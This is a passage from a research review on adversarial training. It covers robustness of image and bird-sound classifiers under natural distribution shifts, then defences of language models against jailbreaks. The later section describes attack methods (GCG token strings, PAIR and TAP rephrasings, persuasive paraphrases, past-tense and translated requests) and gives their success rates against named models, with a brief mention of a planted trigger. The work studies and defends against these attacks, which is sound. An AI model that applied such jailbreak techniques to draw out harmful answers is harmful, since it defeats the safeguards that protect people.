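Researchers disagree about what a detector should do with an adversarially perturbed photograph of a familiar object. Hein and colleagues welcomed low confidence on such images because they considered the images off the data manifold. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats rejecting them as an error, because the object still belongs to a class the network was trained on. A detector cannot satisfy both, so a robust detection score depends partly on whether its designers count a small step orthogonal to the manifold as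 leaving the data.

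## Benchmarks of natural shifts

Most of the tests so far used altered or generated images. A deployed classifier mostly receives ordinary photographs, but from cameras and places that its training set did not include. Several large benchmarks measure whether adversarial training helps with such photographs.

### Photographs from thinly sampled places

It is doubtful that such photographs are off the manifold. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) cites an experiment in which people were about as accurate on ImageNetV2, a newer set of unmodified photographs, as on the original ImageNet test set that it imitates. For ObjectNet, another test set, workers photographed household objects in their own homes, from many angles and against many backgrounds. A chair lying on a bed is as natural a sight as a chair at a table, but the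 training set contains fewer photographs of chairs on beds.

Waterbirds is a dataset of birds pasted onto landscapes, designed so that 95% of its training images show landbirds over land or waterbirds over water. Images of landbirds over water are rare in the training set, so a classifier can get them wrong even though they lie on the data manifold.

In the experiments on robustly trained models, adversarial training mainly lowered sensitivity off the manifold and left many errors along it. These results suggest that it should help when a new camera adds noise or blur, but make little difference when the pose or background is new.

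### Effective and relative robustness

A more accurate network usually does better on shifted images too, so a plain comparison of accuracies mixes up robustness and general quality. Taori and colleagues separate the two with a baseline $\beta$. They plot the accuracy of ordinary networks on the standard test against their accuracy on the shifted test, and fit a trend. Effective robustness is a network's accuracy on the shifted test beyond what the trend predicts:

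$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Relative robustness compares the network $f'$ that received some treatment, such as adversarial training, with the same network $f$ without it:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

Suppose ordinary networks with 76% accuracy on the standard test get 64% on the shifted one, and those with 60% get 46%. Adversarial training takes a network from 76% to 60% on the standard test and from 64% to 52% on the shifted one. Its effective robustness is $52-46=+6$ points and its relative robustness is $52-64=-12$ points, whereas a useful treatment needs both to be positive. The network does better on the shifted test than its standard accuracy would suggest, but a user would still have been better off without adversarial training.

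### Two hundred ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. The collection includes 78 ordinary models, 86 with a treatment meant to make them robust, and 30 trained on much more data. Seven of the conditions are natural shifts, and most of the others are synthetic, such as added noise, simulated fog and adversarial attacks.

On four test sets collected separately from ImageNet, accuracy on the standard test strongly predicted accuracy on the shifted one, with an $r^2$ between 0.83 and 1.00. Most of the robustness treatments left networks on this trend line. Robustness to synthetic shifts was also a poor guide to robustness to natural ones. Among non-standard models, effective robustness (accuracy beyond what the trend line predicts) on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness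 to adversarial attacks.

Adversarial training did have an effect on video. Standard accuracy here is a network's accuracy on one frame of each video, and shifted accuracy is its accuracy on the worst frame within ten frames of that one. Neighbouring frames look nearly the same to people, so this is the natural shift closest to a small perturbation. The first two rows of the table give averages over adversarially trained networks. The last row gives results for a single network on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

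| Test | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video frames) | +6.7 points | −8.5 points |
| YTBB-Robust (video frames) | +4.9 points | −0.7 points |
| ImageNet-R (one network) | +22.7 points | +5.7 points |

Subtracting relative from effective robustness gives the loss that the trend predicts from lower standard accuracy. On the first video test this is about 15 points, so adversarial training recovered less than half of what it cost. (The calculation is rough, because the averages for relative robustness cover only ResNet50 networks.)

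ImageNet-R is an exception to the general pattern, and texture is a likely reason. A painting of a dog keeps the outline but not the texture of the fur, and adversarial training discourages networks from using fine texture. The network in the table also filters noise out of its internal features, so adversarial training may not be the only cause of the improvement.

Only training on more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On ImageNetV2, the best network lost 7.5 points of accuracy instead of the expected 8.6. A network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Removing up to 31 of every 32 training images lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness. Adding more images of the same kinds therefore does not seem to give the benefit of adding new kinds.

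Newer testbeds put more emphasis on measuring robustness to attacks and to natural shifts in the same models. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) introduced *ARES-Bench*, which covers 55 ImageNet models, four real-world shifts, three synthetic shifts and a range of attacks. Other studies found that adversarial training can worsen performance under some natural shifts, and that the protection it gives against attacks is sensitive to natural shifts.

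### Reliance on spurious features

A core feature determines the label, while a spurious feature, such as the water behind a waterbird, is only correlated with the label in the training data. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows how adversarial training can make a model depend more on spurious features.

Their model is linear. It predicts a number $Y$ from normally distributed features, and only the core features affect $Y$. For weights $\theta$ and a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, they prove that the average squared error under attack is

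$$L(\theta) = \left(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\right)\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\right)^2.$$

Here $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the average squared error without an attack, and $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$ is the most an attacker can move the prediction. As in the two-weight classifier, $\|\theta\|_q$ is the length of the weight vector for an $L_2$ attack and the sum of the absolute values of the weights for an $L_\infty$ attack.

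The table compares a model that uses only a core feature with one that also uses a spurious feature. Each feature has variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. $Y$ equals the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

| Weights (core, spurious) | Error without attack | Error under $L_2$ attack | Error under $L_\infty$ attack | Error without attack if the correlation disappears |
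|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

Ordinary training produces the first model. $L_2$ adversarial training produces the second, because splitting the weight between two features shortens the weight vector from 1 to 0.76, so an attack changes the output less. Shrinking the core weight alone reduces the error under attack only to 0.32. But the second model's error rises from 0.03 to 0.19 if the features become independent, as they might in data from a new place.

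Splitting the weight has no such benefit under $L_\infty$ training. The absolute weights add up to 1 in both models, so using the spurious feature only adds error, and the best spurious weight is exactly zero. But if the spurious feature's values are multiplied by three, a weight of 0.1 gives the same predictions as 0.3 did before. The absolute weights then add up to 0.8, and the error under $L_\infty$ attack falls to 0.29. In this example, $L_\infty$ training starts to use the spurious feature once its scale is more than about 1.1 times that of the core feature.

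Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, half with $L_2$ budgets and half with $L_\infty$ budgets. On ImageNet-9, in which objects have been cut out and pasted onto other backgrounds, they compared accuracy on backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on random backgrounds. Nine of the ten $L_2$ networks, but only five of the ten $L_\infty$ networks, lost more accuracy from random backgrounds than ordinary networks did. With an $L_2$ budget of 5, a ResNet50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, against 9.7% for an ordinary one. On Waterbirds, all ten $L_2$ networks and six of the ten $L_\infty$ networks had a larger accuracy gap between common and rare combinations of bird and background than ordinary networks did. The linear model predicts this difference between the norms.

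Their ObjectNet comparison is weaker evidence. They found a lower ratio of ObjectNet to ImageNet accuracy in adversarially trained networks and attribute this to spurious features. But ordinary networks with low accuracy can also have a low ratio. Taori and colleagues fit their linear trend to the log-odds of each accuracy, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If that line has slope 1 and ordinary networks with 76% on ImageNet get 30% on ObjectNet, then ordinary networks with 56% on ImageNet get only 15%. The ratio falls from 0.39 to 0.26 without any adversarial training. The background swaps also compare networks of different accuracy, but they change only the background, so they test the explanation more directly.

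A further experiment shows why training against an attacker favours the use of spurious features. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green, so that the tint partly predicted the class, and trained networks on them without adversarial training. When the test images had the same tints, the more reliably the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack. A second source of information makes a network harder to fool, even if it is unrelated to the object.

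### When the effect reverses

Adversarial training can also reduce reliance on spurious features. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analyse a classifier with one core and one spurious feature. The spurious feature agrees with the label in a share $\zeta$ of the training examples and in half of the test examples. Because full adversarial training is hard to analyse, they replace it with a simpler procedure:

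1. Fit a linear classifier to the original data.
2. Move every example one small step in the direction that most harms this classifier.
3. Fit a second classifier to the moved examples, and compare the two on the test data.

$L_2$ steps did not consistently improve the second classifier, and they made it worse when the spurious feature was both reliable in training and easier to separate than the core feature. $L_\infty$ steps often improved the classifier when $\zeta$ was moderate, but when $\zeta$ was high, they improved it only if the core feature was easier to separate.

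A rough calculation with averages explains most of this. Suppose that for label $+1$ the core feature averages 1. The spurious feature averages $+1$ when it agrees with the label and $-1$ when it does not, so with $\zeta=0.7$ its average is 0.4. An $L_\infty$ step of 0.2 lowers both averages by the same amount, to 0.8 and 0.2. The spurious feature's average falls from 40% to 25% of the core feature's, so using it helps the second classifier less.

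If the spurious feature is stronger, with averages of $\pm2$ and $\zeta=0.95$, its overall average is 1.8. The same step then leaves 0.8 for the core feature and 1.6 for the spurious one. The ratio of spurious to core rises from 1.8 to 2, so the second classifier relies more on the spurious feature. This happens because subtracting the same amount from both features always removes a larger share of the weaker one.

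An $L_2$ step instead follows the first classifier's weights, so it mostly attacks the feature that the classifier uses most. In the first example, if the classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, an $L_2$ step of comparable size leaves about 0.72 and 0.34. This raises the ratio from 0.40 to 0.47, which favours the spurious feature.

Wang and colleagues got similar results when they perturbed the data at every training step, as real adversarial training does. But they used only artificial data, because the separability of features in real photographs is hard to measure. So nobody can use the theory to predict whether $L_\infty$ training will help or harm on a given dataset. The theory is at least compatible with the mixed results for $L_\infty$ networks on swapped backgrounds.

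### Robust accuracy on shifted images

The results so far concern accuracy on shifted images without an attack. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured whether protection against attacks survives a shift. It tested 706 robustly trained models on 23 shifts, eight natural and 15 corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. For each model, it attacked the shifted images with the same budget as in training.

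The table gives the average loss of robust accuracy, with natural shifts and corruptions weighted equally. The last column extends the trend to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training data and budget | Average loss under shift | Projected robust accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 18 points | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$, 0.5 | 20 points | 71% |
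| ImageNet, $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 27 points | 43% |

Under most shifts, robust accuracy on the shifted data is linearly related to robust accuracy on the original distribution, with an $R^2$ above 0.9. The OODRobustBench website notes that this does not follow from the similar trend for plain accuracy, because models with higher robust accuracy tend to have lower plain accuracy.

They describe the trend as diminishing returns, because the most robust models lose the most points. Under shift, the robust accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 model in their main comparison fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, and that of the worst fell from 43.3% to 25.3%. But the best model lost slightly less in proportion, keeping 63% of its robust accuracy while the worst kept 58%. Each extra point of robust accuracy without shift came with about 0.7 extra points under shift, but only 0.1 for fog on ImageNet.

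The projections are less certain than the fit suggests. No CIFAR-10 model in that comparison had more than 71% robust accuracy, so the projections extend the line far beyond the data. Li and colleagues also found that the models departing from the trend were mostly the better ones.

Some shifts did much more damage than the average. On CIFAR-10 with the $L_\infty$ budget, robust accuracy fell by 30 points in fog, 32 with altered contrast and 38 on CIFAR10-R, a set of renditions. Low contrast had also removed most of the protection in the blind-spot study. Part of the loss occurs because the attacker keeps the full budget of 8/255 while the differences between the object and its background shrink. One training method lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average of 9, although it ranked 22nd on ordinary images.

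The models were also tested against attacks not used in their training. For CIFAR-10 models with the $L_\infty$ budget, robust accuracy under the usual attack predicted robust accuracy under an attack that changes the colours, but had almost no relation to robust accuracy under one that bends the image slightly. A standard adversarially trained ResNet18 had 49.4% robust accuracy under the usual attack and 19.1% on average under four attacks with other kinds of limits. Bending an image slightly is probably closer to moving it along the manifold, so the result for that attack agrees with the earlier finding that training against pixel attacks gives little protection against such movements.

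Higher plain accuracy under shift did not come with higher robust accuracy. Two leading methods for corrupted images had 80.3% and 83.5% plain accuracy on the shifted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 64.6% for the adversarially trained ResNet18. Their robust accuracy on those images was 0.0% and 0.5%, compared with 30.2% for the ResNet18. A developer who wants both plain and robust accuracy under shift has to train for both, but one method that combined adversarial training with a technique for generalising across datasets did worse than adversarial training alone.

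VR, a method designed to defend against unforeseen attacks, scored slightly above the trend. On the same ResNet18, it reached 31.4% robust accuracy under shift but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 83.4% to 72.9%.

### Corrupted images

For images, adversarial training helps most clearly with corruptions. Li and colleagues found that among adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, plain accuracy on clean images explained about 80% of the variation in plain accuracy on images with Gaussian or shot noise. An earlier study found almost no such relation among normally trained models. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to adversarial training, which makes networks more accurate on corrupted images. Normally trained networks with similar accuracy on clean images can differ widely in their accuracy on noisy ones.

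*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) compared ordinary, adversarial and certified training on 15 corruptions of MNIST digits. Certified training replaces the attack used in adversarial training with a calculation of the worst possible output. For example, suppose a network computes $2-\max(0, x_1+x_2)$, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the maximum and the output both lie between 0 and 2. Certified training carries such intervals through every layer and minimises the loss at the worst end of the final interval.

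The effect depended heavily on the corruption. Certified training helped with digits reduced to their edges, adversarial training did better with added stripes, and both failed when the whole image became brighter. The failure on brightness may have the same cause as the blind spots, since in both cases the background is no longer black.

Mao and colleagues measured the ratio of accuracy on corrupted images to accuracy on ordinary ones. On MNIST, a higher ratio means almost the same thing as higher accuracy on corrupted images, because a network adversarially trained with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 was 99.43% accurate on ordinary digits, against 99.50% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network was 78.71% accurate on ordinary images and the ordinary network 91.27%, so the adversarially trained network's ratio has to be 16% higher just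 to match the ordinary network's accuracy on corrupted images. Moayeri and colleagues found roughly the same ratio for ordinary and adversarially trained networks on corrupted ImageNet images, so the adversarially trained ones were less accurate on those images.

### Bird sounds in new recording conditions

The best evidence of a practical benefit comes from sound classification. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings that people had made of individual birds, which were usually clear and contained one species. They tested the networks on recordings from fixed microphones in the field, which pick up wind, other noise and several species. Each network learned only the species in its own test set, so unknown species cannot explain the errors.

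The networks receive a spectrogram, an image that shows how loud each frequency is over time. Training used a single-step attack with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 on the standardised spectrogram. The table gives results without any attack for two networks, ConvNeXt and AudioProtoPNet. The score is the average precision for each species, averaged over all species. A perfect score is 1.

| Test set | ConvNeXt, ordinary | ConvNeXt, adversarial | AudioProtoPNet, ordinary | AudioProtoPNet, adversarial |
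|---|---|---|---|---|
| PER | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| NES | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| UHH | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| HSN | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| NBP | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| SSW | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| SNE | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Taori and colleagues would call these gains in relative robustness, which adversarial training rarely achieved on ImageNet. The gain was large on PER, where the recordings are noisy and the calls overlap, and close to zero on NBP, where ordinary training already did well. Heinrich and colleagues also estimated how far each test set was from its training data. Larger shifts tended to go with larger gains, but the rank correlation was only 0.43, which could easily arise by chance with seven test sets. A variant that attacks the network's internal representation of the sound had a correlation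 of 0.75 but smaller average gains (0.01 and 0.03).

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the perturbed inputs. The training method also perturbs the network's weights and penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed inputs, and ordinary training did none of these things. The two variants perturb weights in the same way but choose their input perturbations differently. Their results differ by 0.01 to 0.02, so the choice of input perturbation probably matters somewhat. The rest of the gain could come from perturbing the weights.

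Adversarial training improved the networks' behaviour in new places but gave them almost no protection against attacks on the classification itself. Under such an attack with a budget of 0.05, half the training budget, every network kept less than 1% of its performance.

### What the successes have in common

Adversarial training helped mainly when the shift left the content of the input unchanged. Noise changes every pixel a little, and a field microphone adds hiss and wind to the same song. Training against small perturbations is reasonable preparation for both. ObjectNet and the background swaps change what else is in the picture, which a perturbation of 4/255 is too small to do. This agrees with the distinction between off-manifold noise and thinly sampled regions, but fog and brightness fit it less well. They also leave the object unchanged, but they shift many pixels by a large amount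 in the same direction, which small perturbations do not prepare a network for.

The loss of accuracy on ordinary data matters just as much. On MNIST it was less than a tenth of a point, so almost any gain on corrupted digits outweighed it, but on ImageNet the loss outweighed a real improvement on video frames. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) still lists this loss as one of the two major limitations of adversarial training. The bird-sound networks may have had less accuracy to lose, because ordinary training already did poorly on most of the field recordings. Heinrich and colleagues did not report whether accuracy fell on clear recordings of single birds.

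These explanations are hard to test with benchmarks because adversarial training lowers a network's sensitivity off the manifold but also changes its accuracy, confidence and use of texture and backgrounds. None of these benchmarks measured the tested networks' sensitivity on and off the manifold, or the dimension of their perceptual manifolds. A gain on noisy recordings could therefore come from a flatter function off the manifold or from a general regularising effect unrelated to the manifold.

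Most benchmarks also test each shift at only one strength. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) varied the strength and found that models that did well at one level could do badly at another. CLIP, despite its large-scale training, was sensitive to tiny shifts on tasks that were new to it. A ranking of training methods on ObjectNet might not hold for homes that look slightly more or less like the training photographs.

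A cleaner test would change only the direction of the training perturbations. Using Jacobsen and colleagues' method of splitting noise into tangent and orthogonal parts, researchers could train one network with only orthogonal noise and another with only tangent noise of the same size, then compare them on photographs from new places. If off-manifold sensitivity is what matters in deployment, the network trained with orthogonal noise should do better.

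## Adversarial training of language models in token, embedding and activation space

A slightly altered photograph is still an image that someone could give to a classifier, but a slightly altered embedding (token vector) almost never corresponds to any text. This is because a language model with a list of 32,000 tokens has only 32,000 possible embeddings in a space with thousands of dimensions.

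Suppose two tokens have embeddings of the same length at right angles to each other. They are then $\sqrt2$ times that length apart. A typical perturbation budget in training is 0.05 times the average length, so the other token is about 28 times too far away to reach. Real embeddings are not all at right angles, but *MixAT* (2025) also notes that most perturbed embeddings match no valid text. Developers who train on perturbed embeddings therefore train the model on inputs that no user can type, whether or not the embeddings of real tokens form a manifold. They then judge it on text. (Someone with a copy of the weights can feed the model arbitrary embeddings, but an ordinary user cannot.)

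The desired behaviour is also different, since developers want the model to refuse a harmful request however the user words it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer from a model that would normally refuse. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer.

### Nonsense strings and fluent prompts

Some attacks add a string of tokens that a search algorithm has picked for its effect on the model. The string is a valid input but reads as gibberish, so it is extremely improbable as text. The standard attack of this type is GCG.

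Other attacks rephrase the request in fluent language, for instance by putting it in the past tense, translating it or adding a persuasive reason. In PAIR and TAP, another language model writes the new version. Fluent prompts are plausible text and resemble a natural distribution shift, except that an attacker produces them deliberately.

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish model-specific prompts, which exploit the quirks of one model, from data-specific prompts, which work on many models because the models learned from much the same text. When they tried attacks developed on Llama 3 against five other models, fluent prompts succeeded far more often than GCG's nonsense strings. Adversarially trained models generally resist nonsense strings well but fluent prompts much less reliably.

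### Three places for the perturbation

Most of the methods for preventing jailbreaks train on triples of a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$. An inner loop searches for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely. The outer loop then trains the model to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under that perturbation.

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced R2D2, which perturbs tokens. Writing $x\oplus s$ for the request followed by a string $s$, the objective is

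$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x\oplus s^*) - \log\big(1-p_\theta(\hat y\mid x\oplus s^*)\big)\big] + U(\theta), \qquad s^*=\arg\max_{s}\,\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x\oplus s),$$

where $U(\theta)$ is a term that preserves ordinary answers. The search is slow because it has to try out whole tokens. A single string takes about 20 minutes on a model with 7 billion parameters, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 strings and updates a few of them at each training step.

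Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturb the embeddings $E(x)$ instead:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*) + \log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)\big] + U(\theta), \qquad \delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon}\,\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta).$$

Each token $i$ gets its own perturbation $\delta_i$ with its own budget. Because embeddings are continuous, projected gradient descent works as it does for images, and ten steps are enough. Training took 234,000 passes through the model, compared with about 166 million for R2D2.

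Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation deeper into the network. Let $f$ be the layers before the perturbation and $g$ the layers after it. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, use the ordinary min-max problem with no particular harmful answer in mind:

$$\min_\theta\; \sum_i\, \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\, L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

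Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the attack targeted. The outer problem stays the same, but the inner search becomes

$$\delta_i=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\, L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\, \hat y_i\big).$$

They perturb four layers at once, and only at the positions of the prompt.

Casper and colleagues expect activations to represent concepts more compactly than inputs do, so perturbing activations could trigger a failure that nobody has found a prompt for. They acknowledge that some perturbed activations cannot result from any real input, and they think this lets the method cover unknown failures. The risk is that training effort is wasted on states that never occur. To reduce this risk, they keep every perturbed activation between the smallest and largest unperturbed values in the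 batch. This restriction is loose. For example, if two neurons always have equal values between 0 and 1, the real activations lie on the diagonal of a square, but the restriction allows the whole square.

Later methods mostly change the inner search. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) needs only the harmful request, not a target answer. ReFAT, one of its baselines, trains the model to refuse with a single direction associated with refusal removed from its activations.

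### Keeping ordinary answers unchanged

Without $U(\theta)$, a model could satisfy the objective by refusing everything. R2D2 and the main method of Xhonneux and colleagues use ordinary training on a set of harmless conversations called UltraChat. A common alternative compares the new model with the original one, whose weights are $\theta_0$:

$$U(\theta)=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\sum_z p_{\theta_0}(z\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\theta_0}(z\mid x)}{p_\theta(z\mid x)}\Big].$$

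The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $D$ is a set of harmless prompts. If the original model begins an answer with probability 0.9 and a refusal with probability 0.1, and training changes both to 0.5, the sum is $0.9\log1.8+0.1\log0.2 = 0.37$. It is zero if the probabilities don't change. Sheshadri and colleagues found that this version generally preserved performance better than extra training on conversations.

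Either term constrains the model only on the prompts in its dataset. Ordinary conversations contain few harmless requests that sound harmful, such as asking how to kill a Linux process, so the model's behaviour on those can probably change a lot without much penalty.

### From embeddings to text

Xhonneux and colleagues trained language models on plain harmful requests with perturbed embeddings, then tested them on attacks written in real tokens. The table gives results before and after training. Each attack used 40 harmful requests, and the harmless requests imitate the grammar of the harmful ones.

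| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered | Answer quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% | 8.1 → 7.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% | 6.7 → 5.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 97.5% → 95% | 6.3 → 6.0 |

Training on perturbations that correspond to no text therefore changes behaviour on real text. A control experiment confirms that the perturbations are responsible. With a second loss function, which compares the new model with the original, training lowered GCG's success rate by 52.5 points on Gemma and 25 points on Phi-3. The same training without perturbations lowered it by 2.5 points on Gemma and raised it by 2.5 points on Phi-3.

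The effect on fluent prompts was smaller and less consistent. It also depended on the loss function, since the second loss reduced PAIR's success rate on Phi-3 from 40% to zero. An embedding attack with no size limit still broke every model, so the protection near real embeddings does not extend to the whole space.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a theoretical explanation. They study a simplified transformer that predicts a number from $N$ worked examples in its prompt, where an attacker can change the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ each. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, the error under attack is at most of the order of

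$$\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4} + 1.$$

A larger budget $\varepsilon$ in training lowers this bound if the singular values stay the same. But the inputs in this model are continuous, and the embedding space has no more dimensions than the input space, so every perturbed embedding is the embedding of some possible input unless a singular value is zero. The theory leaves out the gaps between tokens, which make the result surprising in real language models.

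The theory also suggests a penalty on the variance of the singular values. For one model, Vicuna, Fu and Wang added this penalty and also reduced the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1. The share of answers that a judge preferred to a reference model's rose from 37% to 65%, while GCG's success rate rose only from 12.6% to 16.4%. The lower weight could explain the improvement by itself, and varying the strength of the penalty made no consistent difference.

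### Perturbing the activations

Sheshadri and colleagues compared refusal training with and without perturbations on Llama 3 8B. The perturbed version combined embedding and activation perturbations.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success when a harmful answer has already begun | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
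| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Here plain refusal training accounts for most of the improvement on nonsense strings, but it made the model slightly more vulnerable to PAIR, and adding the perturbations reversed that. The figures may overstate the remaining risk, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the answers their automatic grader counted as harmful were harmless.

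This comparison cannot separate the effects of the two types of perturbation. For Llama 2, they also trained a model with embedding perturbations alone, and adding activation perturbations gave the best average robustness. The combination needed about 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2.

Casper and colleagues tested the untargeted version on a classifier that detects descriptions of people being injured. They perturbed activations in the third of its 24 layers and tested the classifier on misleading examples written by people. Perturbing activations improved a combined measure of ordinary and robust performance only about 1% more than perturbing embeddings did. The advantage was much larger on ImageNet, where perturbing pixels often made a network more vulnerable to 18 other types of attack. In some configurations, perturbing either embeddings or activations also made a language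 model respond more strongly to a planted trigger.

### Beyond the type of attack used in training

R2D2 was very effective against GCG, the attack used in its training. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the R2D2 model, compared with 30.2% for Llama 2 13B and 31.8% for Llama 2 7B. *HarmBench* reports smaller gains against PAIR and TAP. In a later test on 40 requests, *MixAT* compared the R2D2 model with Zephyr, a similar model without adversarial training. GCG's success rate was 0% on the R2D2 model and 85% on Zephyr, but persuasive paraphrases still succeeded 65% of the time on the R2D2 model, compared with 87.5% on Zephyr.

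Protection seems to extend to longer strings of the same type. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 result by Fu and colleagues that training on strings of length *n* protects against strings of length roughly *n*².

*MixAT* also compares training on fluent paraphrases with training on continuous perturbations, and combines the two by perturbing the embeddings of paraphrased requests. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-14B. The last column is the share of requests for which at least one of seven tests, including the plain request, got a harmful answer.

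| Training | GCG | Persuasive paraphrases | PAIR | Any test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 57.5% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Embeddings | 5% | 30% | 72.5% | 92.5% |
| Activations | 27.5% | 30% | 42.5% | 75% |
| Paraphrases | 67.5% | 10% | 50% | 85% |
| Paraphrases with perturbed embeddings | 5% | 0% | 7.5% | 15% |

Training on paraphrases gave almost no protection against nonsense strings, and many fluent prompts still worked after training on embeddings. This resembles what Xiao and colleagues found for images, where networks needed training against both pixel attacks and on-manifold attacks. Perturbing the paraphrases also worked better than alternating between paraphrases and perturbed requests. On Llama 3, the attack success rate for any test was 25% with the combination and 37.5% with alternation. It rose to 52.5% when all the perturbed examples came from the original model instead of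 the current one.

Fu and Wang found a smaller difference between nonsense strings and fluent prompts. After they trained six models on perturbed embeddings, the average attack success rate fell from 54% to 14% for GCG, which uses nonsense strings, and from 42% to 10% for PAIR, which uses fluent prompts. But the average share of answers that the judge preferred to the reference model's also fell, from 83% to 47%, so some of the protection may come from the models becoming less willing or able to answer anything.

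Hu and colleagues argue that the main problem is poor coverage of the ways people can phrase a request. They write many fluent prompts for each harmful answer using a diffusion language model, which can fill in a prompt to match a given answer. They then train on these prompts with perturbed embeddings. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on 100 requests.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Prompts from the diffusion model | Any of five attacks |
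|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 98% | 100% |
| Embeddings | 4% | 13% | 88% | 88% |
| Activations | 9% | 15% | 94% | 94% |
| Paraphrases and GCG strings, with perturbed embeddings | 4% | 3% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts alone | 20% | 13% | 23% | 88% |
| Diffusion prompts with perturbed embeddings | 8% | 8% | 32% | 36% |

The earlier methods leave models highly vulnerable to attacks written in fluent text. The new method's improvement in the fourth column is less impressive than it looks, because its training prompts came from the same generator, although for different requests. On PAIR, which was not used in its training, it did better than training on embeddings but not better than the mixture of paraphrases and strings. On Qwen2.5-14B, it reduced the success rate for any attack to 18%, and no PAIR attack succeeded.

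Random alterations of the text succeeded on 88% of requests against a model trained on diffusion prompts alone. Adding perturbed embeddings to the training reduced this to zero, so continuous perturbations still provide robustness that fluent examples do not.

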